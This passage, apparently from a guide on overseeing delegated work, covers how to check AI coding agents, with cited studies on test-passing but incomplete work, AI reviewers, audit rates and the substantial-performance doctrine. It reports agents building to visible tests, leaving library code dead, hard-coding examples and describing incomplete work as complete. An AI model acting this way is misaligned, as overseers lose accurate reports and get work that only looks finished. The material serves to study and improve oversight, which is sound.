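The same comparison determines when to stop looking for individual defects. Testing should continue as long as the next test costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a company estimates that five defects remain, each of which would cost it $200, and another reviewer costs $300. If a third reviewer is expected to find half of the defects, the review would save about $500 and be worth paying for. A fourth reviewer who found half of the rest would save only about $250, so the company should stop after the third and accept that two or three defects probably remain. If the third reviewer finds eight new defects, the estimate was wrong, and the company should make a new estimate before deciding whether to stop.

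## When the delegate passes the test and misses the request

Suppose the company with the customer database wants a script that its staff can run every month to merge new duplicates. The company checks the work by running a query on September's table, which finds no duplicates left. The agent could pass this check by merging September's duplicates one by one and attaching a script that doesn't work. The query result would be correct, and every merge might be too, but the staff would find in October that the script doesn't work.

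A test like this is correct but partial. Sound work passes it, but so does some work that lacks something the principal asked for. Nearly all tests of open-ended work are partial, which does little harm if the delegate is trying to do the whole job and uses the test to catch mistakes. But a delegate that stops as soon as its work passes may skip anything the test doesn't check.

This is different from cheating on a faulty test. If the query compared email addresses character by character, an agent could add a full stop to one address in each pair, and the query would miss the duplicates. The company could respond by fixing the query or looking for suspicious edits. Neither would help against an agent that merged September's duplicates properly, because even a perfect query on the same table would find no duplicates.

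In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a related habit observed while training and evaluating such agents. An agent would guess which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones itself, and stop as soon as they passed. It didn't tamper with tests or hard-code answers, so a monitor looking for cheating would have found nothing. In Fu's example, an agent tests whether a function returns an empty list when given an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. This is a practitioner's observation, but a controlled experiment has since produced similar behavior.

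### Building to the test

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, the set of web page components that Microsoft uses in products such as Teams. The original works with React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to write an equivalent for another framework, Angular. The instructions specified a reusable library, a set of parts that other programmers can put into their own pages, and expressly ruled out one big demo. The agents could look up any detail of the original's behavior in its code.

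The three Microsoft researchers scored the results with 222 automatic tests that click, type and drag in a browser. The original passes all 222, and so would a correct copy. A library shows nothing on the screen until a page uses it, so the tests need a demo page to run on. An agent can therefore pass a sorting test either by building sorting into the library and having the demo call it, or by writing the sorting directly into the demo.

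In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards. In the second, the agents could run the tests as often as they liked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The researchers told them the tests were a development aid, not the goal. The third condition was the same, but without that warning and some of the advice on how to work. GitHub's Copilot agent did the task three times in each condition with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5, for a total of 18 runs.

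The researchers then examined four functions of each table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. They called a function's library code dead if the demo used its own copy instead. In other cases, the library had no working code for the function.

| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with dead or absent library code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
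| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without it | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without it | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviors. They had checked their work with small tests of their own, which didn't cover clicking and dragging. One agent considered a fuller test in a browser but decided it was unnecessary.

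Eleven of the twelve agents with access to the tests ran them, and all eleven scored 221 or 222. In seven of those runs, the library code for at least one function was dead or missing. One GPT-5.5 agent put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library, but reported that it had built standalone components. The twelfth agent never ran the tests and scored 161. It delivered an incomplete library, much like the agents without access to the tests.

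To confirm which code was dead, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's column-resizing function with one that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own copy. The same change to a Claude library made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The tests still passed when the researchers disabled any of the twelve pieces of dead code, and some failed when they disabled any of the three pieces of live code used for comparison. An overseer can use this check on other work too. If disabling a component changes no test result, either nothing uses the component or the tests don't cover it.

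The sample is too small to say much about which model is more prone to this. With access to the tests, Claude left library code dead or absent in two of six runs and GPT-5.5 in five of six. If the two were equally prone, a split at least this favorable to Claude would happen by chance about one time in eight. Both of Claude's lapses occurred in runs without the warning, but the researchers changed several instructions at once, and three runs per condition are too few to show which change mattered, if any did. They studied only one task and leave open how common the behavior is elsewhere.

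The comparison with the first condition also needs care, because those six agents delivered no demo that the tests could use. The researchers wrote the demos instead and made them call the libraries. An agent that builds no demo can't put the sorting there instead of in the library. Access to the tests therefore gave the agents a target and a reason to build the demo page, where they could take the shortcut.

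Even the Claude runs with live libraries left out files. All three Claude agents without access to the tests included the file that programmers need to publish the library, along with 10 or 11 test files of their own. None of the six Claude agents with access included either.

It isn't clear whether the agents knew they were falling short. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds like a deliberate choice. But its final message described the component library as complete, which could mean it hadn't noticed the gap. Ma and colleagues discuss both readings without settling on one.

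### Tests the agent never saw

An agent's work can also fall short despite passing tests the agent never saw. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human judgment in two studies. In August 2025, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 jobs from two large open-source projects. The jobs had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's work passed the programmers' hidden tests 38% of the time.

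METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do the job correctly. The researchers estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a human needed for the whole job. They describe this estimate as very rough.

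The larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used a well-known benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, but approved only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. On that scale, the maintainers' approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and they would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed. They refused some patches over style, and others for breaking other code or leaving the original problem unsolved.

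METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These figures are less reliable than the 24-point gap because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

The study shows what an overseer would have received on the first delivery, when the only evidence was a list of passed tests. It doesn't show the best these models could do, because the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

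Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in that study. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR's Joel Becker pointed out that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that rate, a model would reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard about 8 to 16 months after Sonnet 4.5. Its test results would also have improved by then, so they could still differ from the maintainers' judgments.

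Newer models have also done badly when their work was scored on cases they had not seen. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.6 Sol to build AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. The models received written requirements and two example cases for each job, and the researchers scored the finished agents on six withheld cases. Eleven of the 50 agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the withheld cases. One of the eleven had the two examples hard-coded, which is closer to cheating than to building to a test.

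Part of that drop occurred because the withheld cases were harder, as they were designed to cover requirements that the examples left out. Five other tasks allow a fairer comparison because their visible and withheld cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the models had to improve an existing agent. The improved agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the withheld ones.

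Reading the code didn't reveal which of the new agents would fail. With the weakest model excluded, an AI reviewer gave an average of 44.2 points to the code of agents that scored zero on the withheld cases and 45.8 to the code of the rest. Running the agents was far more informative, because 58% of the runs on withheld cases failed basic checks, nearly always by crashing or running out of time.

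### Lowering the pass mark

Overseers can also lose sight of the request by changing the test until the work passes. In March 2010, the health department of Queensland, Australia, launched a new payroll system for about 78,000 employees. The project was 18 months late, and the supplier no longer supported the old system. The test plan classed defects as showstopper, major, minor or cosmetic, and counted an incorrect payroll result as major. The system could leave acceptance testing only when no showstopper or major defects remained.

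The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry (2013) traced what happened to that rule. In May 2009, the project board agreed to disregard the existing grades and ask only whether a problem had to be solved before launch. In July, the parties reclassified a number of major defects as minor. The last round of testing, which began in September, still found 14 showstoppers and 805 major defects. In December, a contract change replaced the rule with a weaker one, which required no showstoppers and a plan for managing everything else. It also declared that the system had passed.

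The test manager, who worked for an independent firm, reported in January 2010 that 26 showstoppers and major defects remained. He warned that there would be many problems in live use and that nobody could say how many or how serious. The board launched the system anyway, and the Commission found that the system's faults contributed materially to employees receiving the wrong pay or none.

The board had narrowed another check. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), the project compared individual employees' pay under the old and new systems only once, for a 10% sample, eight months before launch. Later comparisons used totals. In February 2010, the totals differed by only A$30,000, but that comparison left out casual staff and overtime. Large errors can also cancel out in a total. Overpaying 1,000 people by A$500 and underpaying another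 1,000 by A$470 would produce the same A$30,000 difference. The software's maker recommended a full comparison of individual pay, but the board considered it too large and complex.

The responsible departments argued that the old system might have failed and left everyone unpaid, and that an outside adviser had rated launching as less risky than continuing. This may have been a good reason to launch, but it didn't make the defects less serious. The board could have recorded both the failed test and its decision to launch anyway. That would have kept the warning visible to the people who had to prepare for wrong payments.

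The Commission concluded that even a system built to the original written scope would have failed entirely as a payroll system. IBM, the contractor, thought its job was to deliver what the scope document described, while the government expected a system that paid people correctly. When a test failed, they argued over whether it had exposed a defect or a new requirement.

### What to add to a partial test

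A company can make it harder for an agent to build to a test by withholding some of the cases. For the monthly script, it could give the agent September's table and keep August's for the acceptance test. Hiding only the tests' code is not enough, because the agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment never saw the code and still built to the tests. One agent ran them 114 times.

Withholding every test is also a problem, because the delegate gets no help in finding its mistakes. The agents without tests missed between 15% and 33% of the tested behaviors. In a small follow-up by Wang, Qian and colleagues, the average score for PDF translation rose from 0 with no example cases to 34 with two, and four examples did no better than two. A sensible compromise is to show a few cases and withhold others. Once the overseer tells the delegate which withheld cases failed, the delegate can tailor its work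 to those too, so the company needs new ones for the next attempt.

Withheld tests can also be unfair to the delegate. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tasks that had several reasonable interpretations but tests that accepted only one. Because a delegate can't object to a test it hasn't seen, the overseer should be able to point to the instruction or well-known custom that each withheld test enforces.

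Having someone other than the delegate write the tests also helps, but this takes a second person's time and has limited value if the people under pressure to finish can change the pass mark. In Queensland, an independent firm found the defects and reported them clearly, but the board launched the system anyway.

If the company adds only one check, it should probably be to use the result as its eventual users would. An employee who ran the monthly script on October's data, without the agent's help, would find out within minutes that it didn't work. Checking a library this way requires writing a page that uses it. The six demos that Ma and colleagues wrote were between 1,240 and 3,392 lines of code each. A demo can also hide gaps in the library. One of the six accidentally supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and when the researchers removed that navigation from the demo,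 the library's score fell from 170 to 148.

Some requirements, such as clear documentation and readable code, need a person's judgment. The principal should write them down, but somebody also has to check that they are met. Every version of the Microsoft task included the instruction to build a reusable library, but GPT-5.5 still left library code unused or missing in five of its six runs with access to the tests. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. The maintainers refused about a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted. They rated about 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the refusals were probably over finishing touches. In such cases, sending back a short list of corrections usually takes less effort than rejecting the work and starting again.

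## Who should check, and when

An employee who runs the monthly merging script will soon find out whether it works, but a company that delegates hundreds of tasks a week can't have someone try every result. It can ask the agent to check its own work, have a second AI model review it, or write an automatic check. Each kind of checker has different evidence and is likely to miss different mistakes.

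| Checker | Evidence available | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that did the work | Everything it read, tried and changed, while the conversation lasts | Its own misreading of the request |
| Another AI model | The request, the result, and whatever logs and tools it receives | Requirements nobody listed, and mistakes it would have made too |
| An automatic check | The exact contents of the files or database | Anything its author didn't think of |
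| A person | All of the above, plus knowledge of what the company wanted | Details, when there is too much to read |

An automatic check is usually the best option when somebody can write one. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 tasks that agents had carried out on a computer. Programs that inspected the final state reached the same verdict as the people on 113 tasks, and an AI judge did so on 95. The programs could read an application's stored data directly, while the AI judge often had to guess from what was visible on the screen.

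### When nobody checks

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied how mistakes spread when an agent works unsupervised. The two Amazon researchers turned stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent worked through each chain on one copy of the project, starting a new conversation for every request. After each request, hidden tests checked whether the new feature worked and whether the earlier ones still did. The agent never saw the results, and the next request followed whether or not the tests passed.

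Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but inside the chains they completed between 66% and 84%, depending on the model. Only 51% of attempts ended with a project that passed all the tests, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Arithmetic explains most of the drop from 95% to 51%. An agent that succeeds on 95% of requests will complete 20 independent requests without a failure only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. The agents in the study completed a flawless chain in fewer than two in five attempts, and reached 51% only because they sometimes repaired an earlier mistake. The 51% therefore doesn't prove that one mistake makes the next more likely.

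To test that, Cuadron and Gupta had to separate the effects of who wrote the existing code and whether anyone had verified it. They first gave agents the same request on two versions of a project that had passed all their tests, one built by the agent and one by the human developers. Across eleven models, agents did only 1 percentage point worse on average when they built on their own code, and no model did more than 4 points worse.

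Then they took cases in which an agent had submitted faulty work as complete and gave that agent the next request. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake didn't count twice. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder than average, so the researchers also gave three of the models the same requests on the developers' code.

| Model | Failed on the developers' code | Failed on top of an unnoticed mistake |
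|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 is within the margin of error, but the other two differences are clear. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that failures roughly double overall. So agents can build on agent-written code almost as well as on human code if somebody has verified it.

The agents seldom noticed their mistakes later. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but only tests they could see or had written themselves. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, and the study's figures imply about 9% for the rest. An overseer should therefore give very little weight to an agent's report that its own tests passed.

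Many mistakes broke something that had worked before. In one project, GPT-5.6 added three shortcuts for defining commands, and the next request asked for them to work together. The agent, in a new conversation, saw from the project's history that the shortcuts were new, decided that nobody could be relying on them, and rewrote them. They then worked together, but two no longer worked alone, and those two stayed broken to the end of the chain. In 38.5% of first failures, the work passed all the tests for the new request and only older features broke, so an overseer who checked only the latest request would miss all of these failures.

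An AI judge attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the instructions or conflicted with them. Most of the projects were small, with a median of 424 lines of code when the first chain began, so the rates may differ in a large commercial system.

### Another model as the reviewer

A company could have a second model review each piece of work before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, and paired each wrong piece with a correct one by the same model for the same request. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, and they could write and run their own tests.

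Seven lenient reviewer models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. Three strict ones, all GPT models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work and still accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong work. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at distinguishing correct work from wrong work, but it still accepted 77% of wrong work and rejected 8% of correct work. If 95% of all submissions were correct, the share would rise only to about 96% among those it accepted, and only about 13% of those it rejected would actually be wrong.

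The strict models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, even when they weren't told it was theirs, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. A company that uses a model as a reviewer should at least choose a different model from the one that did the work.

AI judges have done far better when given specific questions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave judges a long piece of work and a single requirement, and asked whether the work met it. They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on requirements that the work met and on those it didn't. The best models were about as reliable as people. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7% and human annotators scored 94.5%. On records of coding work, the scores were 89.4% and 90.5%. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 worked through lists of criteria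 inside a coding tool and agreed with human judges on about 96% of 941 decisions.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a judge. The system writes its criteria from the task alone, before it looks at the agent's work, because a model that does both at once tends to invent criteria that fit what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. A separate step checks for things nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. The system agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another, and it accepted only 1% to 8% of failed tasks, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older systems. An expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to reach this performance, and good criteria accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

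A likely reason these judges did so much better than Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers is that they had a list of specific questions, and the answers were somewhere in the material. Both groups had tools, so access to tools can't explain the difference. Peng and colleagues had also removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. The reviewers of the code chains had to work out for themselves what might be wrong with code whose author had already tested it. Some of that code may also have counted as wrong only because the test was unfair.

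An AI judge seems to need more than a full description of the task. When Advani gave one to a judge looking for false claims of success, the judge did no better than without it. In another set of tasks, judges tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if none had changed anything. Somebody still has to turn the description into questions such as "Did the agent issue the refund?"

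Even a judge with good questions will raise false alarms when the list of requirements is long. Suppose it answers each question correctly 89.4% of the time and its errors are independent. If the work meets all ten of its requirements, the chance of at least one false complaint is 1 − 0.894¹⁰, or about 67%. A person or a program should confirm any complaint before the company rejects the work.

Pairing a human reviewer with an AI helps more than adding more AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. But 81.8% of the points that AI reviewers raised and the humans missed were correct.

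### What one outside message recovers

Someone who tries a result may notice that it doesn't work but not know why. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much that person could achieve by telling the agent only that verification had failed. The agent then had one chance to repair its work before the next request.

The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Gains for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and three of the ten were too small to rule out chance. When an agent repaired its mistake, it failed the next request no more often than it did on verified code. But repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working feature broke, by 3 to 9 points, and the agents made 47 to 294 extra calls to the model per chain.

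Telling the agent which tests had failed was more effective. The table shows the share of mistakes that agents repaired in the conversation where they made them or in a new one.

| Model and conversation | "Verification failed", once | Failing tests named, once | "Verification failed", up to four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same | 30.0% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K3, same | 29.5% | 46.8% | 52.6% |
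| Claude Opus 5.5, new | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, new | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% |

A specific complaint is especially valuable in a new conversation, where an agent told only "verification failed" has to rediscover what it built before it can look for the fault. But specific complaints also led to bigger changes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol broke a working feature in about 12% of repairs when they knew the names of the failing tests, and in 5% to 7% when they didn't. Also, once the agent is told the name of a withheld test, that test can no longer serve as an independent check.

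The checker may also be wrong. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately rejected some correct work on 100 chains, within one continuous conversation. Without supervision, GPT-5.6 completed 44% of the chains and GPT-6 Astra 49%. With accurate messages, they completed 60% and 64%. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered GPT-5.6 to 58% and left GPT-6 Astra at 64%. Rejecting every other correct submission lowered them to 47% and 53%, removing most of the gain from supervision.

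False alarms did more harm in new conversations, where agents trying to fix correct code broke something in 4% to 11% of cases. Opus 5.5 completed 76% of chains with accurate messages, 71% when one correct submission in ten was rejected, and 67% when half were, compared with 69% with no supervision. The company should therefore send a complaint to the agent while it still has the original conversation, if possible. The strict AI reviewers rejected about half of correct work and missed about half of the mistakes, so using one of them to approve every request would probably achieve little.

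### Human review as a limited budget

When AI speeds up the work, people have more of it to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose management wanted to double the number of pull requests per engineer. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they take effect. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

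| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, which the company spread over more and more work.

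The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps the AI reviews made up for the missing human ones, or the human reviews had never caught many serious faults. But changes can introduce plenty of defects without being reversed, and some defects take longer than a few months to cause trouble. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse. They studied one company with unusually generous AI budgets.

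Recorded human review is even rarer in open-source software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them and visible human involvement in only 16%. People may have reviewed more than that, since someone can read a change without leaving a comment. In projects with both AI and human authors, people were visibly involved in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an AI tool, so counting comments overstates how much people reviewed.

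People don't seem to check AI work differently just because they distrust it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most trusted AI-written changes less at first but described much the same checks for AI-written and human-written changes. What people do may differ from what they report. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to approval.

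Since reviewers can't read everything carefully, they should start where an hour of their time prevents the most harm. Let p be the chance that the work is defective, d the chance that the reviewer would notice, H the harm that catching the defect would prevent, and t the hours needed. The value of an hour of review is then

pdH/t.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all defects. A script for an internal report has a 10% chance of a $200 defect and takes half an hour to review, so reviewing such scripts saves an average of $20 per hour. A change to the payment system takes an hour to review and has only a 2% chance of a defect, but the defect would cost $20,000, so reviewing such changes saves an average of $200 per hour. The reviewer should therefore check the payment system first, although the script is five times as likely to be wrong. The reviewer should also spend some hours on work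 chosen at random, because otherwise nobody will find out whether the estimated chances of a defect are accurate.

### How many claims to audit

Random audits can also discourage a delegate from making claims it can't support. Suppose a contractor gains g by claiming to have done a test that never took place, as long as nobody checks, and loses L if caught. If the company audits a share a of claims and always recognizes a false one, the contractor's expected gain from a false claim is

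(1 − a)g − aL.

This is negative when a > g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 9, the company has to audit more than 10% of claims. If the contractor can lose only as much as a successful lie would bring in, the company has to audit more than half. The contractor also mustn't be able to predict which claims the company will audit.

If an audit detects a false claim with probability d, the required audit rate rises to g/(d(g + L)). With the same g and L, an auditor who catches half of the false claims has to audit more than 20% of claims. An auditor who catches 23%, as Opus 5.5 did when reviewing code, would have to audit more than 43%. If the auditor caught about 5%, as Opus 4.8 did, even auditing every claim wouldn't be enough to deter false ones.

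This reasoning assumes that the delegate weighs gains against losses, which an AI agent may not do. An agent that starts a new conversation for every task doesn't remember last week's audit, and it doesn't pay a fine. Many of its false claims are also honest mistakes, which the threat of a penalty can't prevent because the agent doesn't know it is making them.

Penalties can still influence the agent's supplier, which can add checks or retrain the model. During training, lower scores for false claims could make the model less likely to make them, but could also teach it to make false claims that auditors miss. Once an agent is at work, audits mainly measure how often it is wrong. If the company audits 10% of the results, about 90% of the wrong ones will get through, so it also needs to check every result that could do serious damage.

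### Before anything depends on the result

The same check is more useful if it comes before the next step. Cuadron and Gupta advise people to run or try out a result before giving the agent a request that builds on it. In their chains, 73% of later requests used something that an earlier request had introduced. Postponing the check may be risky even when the next request is unrelated to the last one. Requests that didn't touch the faulty code still failed 14 to 26 percentage points more often than on the developers' code, though those estimates are imprecise. If a check has to wait, it is safer to start the next job from the last version that somebody verified.

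Automatic checks are cheap enough to run after every step. Running the hidden tests once cost an estimated tenth of a cent, though writing and maintaining them cost extra. People should check the steps where a mistake would affect later steps. In the customer database, the agent standardizes the addresses before it looks for duplicates. A data manager who examines 50 addresses between these two steps can notice that the apartment numbers have disappeared. Once the agent has merged the records, the manager would have to work out which of the 2,214 merged pairs were really two neighbors with the same name.

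The company also needs a check before any step that it can't undo, even if nothing else builds on that step. Checking the merges can wait for an audit as long as the log exists, because it contains both original records. But the company needs a check before it deletes the log or sends the next advertising campaign. The merge erased the refusals of 38 customers, and restoring their settings after the campaign won't undo the emails they have already received.

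## Paying for work that falls slightly short

When a check reveals a defect in otherwise sound work, the two sides have to settle how much of the price the delegate still gets. Suppose the company with the customer database hired an outside supplier to merge the duplicates for $10,000, payable on completion. The supplier merges more than 2,000 pairs but misses 40, which would cost $400 to find and merge. If completion means doing exactly what the contract required, the company owes nothing and still keeps a nearly perfect table.

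The doctrine of substantial performance prevents this, and the supplier would get $9,600. Courts developed the rule mainly for buildings, because an owner can't hand back a house with one badly hung door and the builder can't sell it to someone else. Merged customer records are similar because they are useless to anyone but the company.

### All or nothing

In an English case from 1615, one man promised to deliver a cow and another promised to pay 50 shillings for it. The court let the seller sue for the money without showing that he had delivered the cow, because it treated the two promises as separate. Open Casebook's *Protection of the Exchange Relationship*, a law textbook chapter, traces how judges later made such promises depend on each other, so that a buyer could refuse to pay until the seller had performed. This raised the question of how closely the seller's performance had to match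 the promise before the buyer owed payment.

In *Boone v. Eyre* (1777), Lord Mansfield considered whether a buyer must still pay when the seller has broken one of his promises. The seller had transferred a West Indian plantation and the enslaved people on it, whom the law treated as property, for £500 and a further £160 a year for life. The buyer stopped the yearly payments, arguing that the seller had not legally owned the people. Mansfield distinguished promises that go to the whole of the bargain from promises that concern only a part. If the seller breaks a promise of the second kind, and money can make up for it, the buyer must still pay but can claim damages. Otherwise, the buyer could have kept the plantation and stopped the yearly payments because the seller lacked title to a single enslaved person.

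Judges did not apply this distinction everywhere. In *Cutter v Powell* (1795), the King's Bench refused to award a widow anything for the weeks her husband had worked as a ship's second mate before he died on the way from Jamaica to Liverpool. His contract promised him thirty guineas (£31.50) if he did his duty for the whole voyage. Lord Kenyon noted that the usual wage was £4 a month and that the voyage generally took two months. The mate stood to earn nearly four times as much as usual in return for the risk of earning nothing, which Kenyon called "a kind of insurance".

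That is a reasonable way to read the mate's contract. Even with a one in three chance of finishing the voyage, he could have expected £10.50 on average, compared with £8 at the usual rate. But it is a poor reason for paying nothing to a supplier who charged an ordinary price, because that supplier got no premium for the risk.

An all-or-nothing rule also treats someone who nearly finishes worse than someone who never starts. A New Hampshire court made this point in *Britton v. Turner* (1834), about a farmhand who agreed to work for a year for $120 and left without good cause after nine and a half months. If he had never turned up, he would have owed only the small cost of finding a replacement, but under an all-or-nothing rule he would have gone unpaid for nine and a half months of work. The court upheld an award of $95, exactly his share of the $120 for the time he worked, and said that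 employers could deduct any losses the departure had caused.

Many courts of the time disagreed with the decision. It is also not an example of substantial performance, because the farmhand plainly hadn't finished. He received the value of the work he had done, while a delegate who has substantially performed gets the contract price minus a deduction.

### The wrong pipe

The best-known American case on the doctrine of substantial performance is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, decided by New York's highest court in 1921. Jacob & Youngs built a country house for Kent at a cost of more than $77,000, and he moved in when work stopped in June 1914. The contract required pipe made by one manufacturer, Reading. In March 1915, Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other manufacturers. *Contract Doctrine, Theory & Practice* (Verkerke, 2014) reprints the opinions.

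The other brands differed from Reading pipe only in the name stamped on them every six or seven feet, and Kent's architect had inspected the pipe when it arrived without noticing. The architect ordered the builders to replace it, but most of it was already inside the walls, so they would have had to demolish large parts of a finished house. They refused and sued for the remaining $3,483.46, about 4.5% of the price. The trial judge wouldn't let them show that the other pipe was just as good, and directed a verdict for Kent.

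The higher court ruled for the builders by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a builder can sometimes still be paid after a "trivial and innocent" omission. No formula determines which omissions are trivial, so a court has to weigh the purpose of the requirement, the desire behind it, the excuse for departing from it and the cruelty of enforcing it. A change that is harmless in plumbing might matter a great deal in a work of art.

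Cardozo limited this leniency. Builders aren't free to install whatever they consider just as good, and a change that frustrates the purpose of the contract is never acceptable. A builder who deliberately departs from the contract can't use the doctrine. The parties may also agree that payment depends on every detail, but they must say so clearly, because a court won't assume they meant to punish small faults so harshly.

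Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the builders had been grossly careless. They had checked the first delivery, about 1,000 feet of pipe, and found that it came from Reading. After that, the plumbing foreman ordered pipe by length without naming a manufacturer, and nobody looked at the stamps. When workers later uncovered about 900 feet, only 70 feet was Reading pipe. McLaughlin also objected to asking whether the other pipe was as good as Reading's, because Kent had agreed to pay for Reading pipe and was entitled to it even if his preference was "a mere whim".

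The dissent is right that a principal shouldn't have to justify every preference. A company may want its customer table in a particular format for reasons it would rather not explain to a supplier. But the contract may not have protected Kent's preference. Goldberg (2015), in *Rethinking Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, argues that the result followed from existing New York law, and considers a clause in the trial record an easier route to the same result. The clause made any named brand a standard of quality and required a builder who wanted to use another brand to get the architect's written approval. If the other pipe met the standard, the builders' only fault was not asking for that approval.

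Another clause, harder to reconcile with the decision, required the builders to tear out and replace any work that didn't fully match the specifications, whenever anyone discovered it. After losing, Kent cited this clause and asked for a new hearing. The court replied that the promise to replace defective work was just another promise, and that the builders owed only damages for breaking it over a trivial and innocent defect. Some critics therefore doubt Cardozo's assurance that clear words would have been enough. However, the clause also let the owner keep the defective work and take the difference in value, which is close to what the court imposed.

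Goldberg makes a different criticism, that New York let a jury's finding of substantial performance override an architect's honest refusal to certify the work.

### When a shortfall is too serious

If the work falls too far short, the delegate has committed a material breach, and the principal may end the contract and withhold payment. After a minor breach, the principal must still pay but can claim damages. To decide whether a breach is material, American courts often use five factors from section 241 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law. New Jersey Courts' *Bilateral Contracts* (1998), a model instruction for juries, lists them. The table applies them to the missed duplicates and to a worse outcome, in which the supplier merged the records of 300 pairs of different people and discarded the originals.

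| Factor | 40 missed duplicates | 300 wrong merges, originals lost |
|---|---|---|
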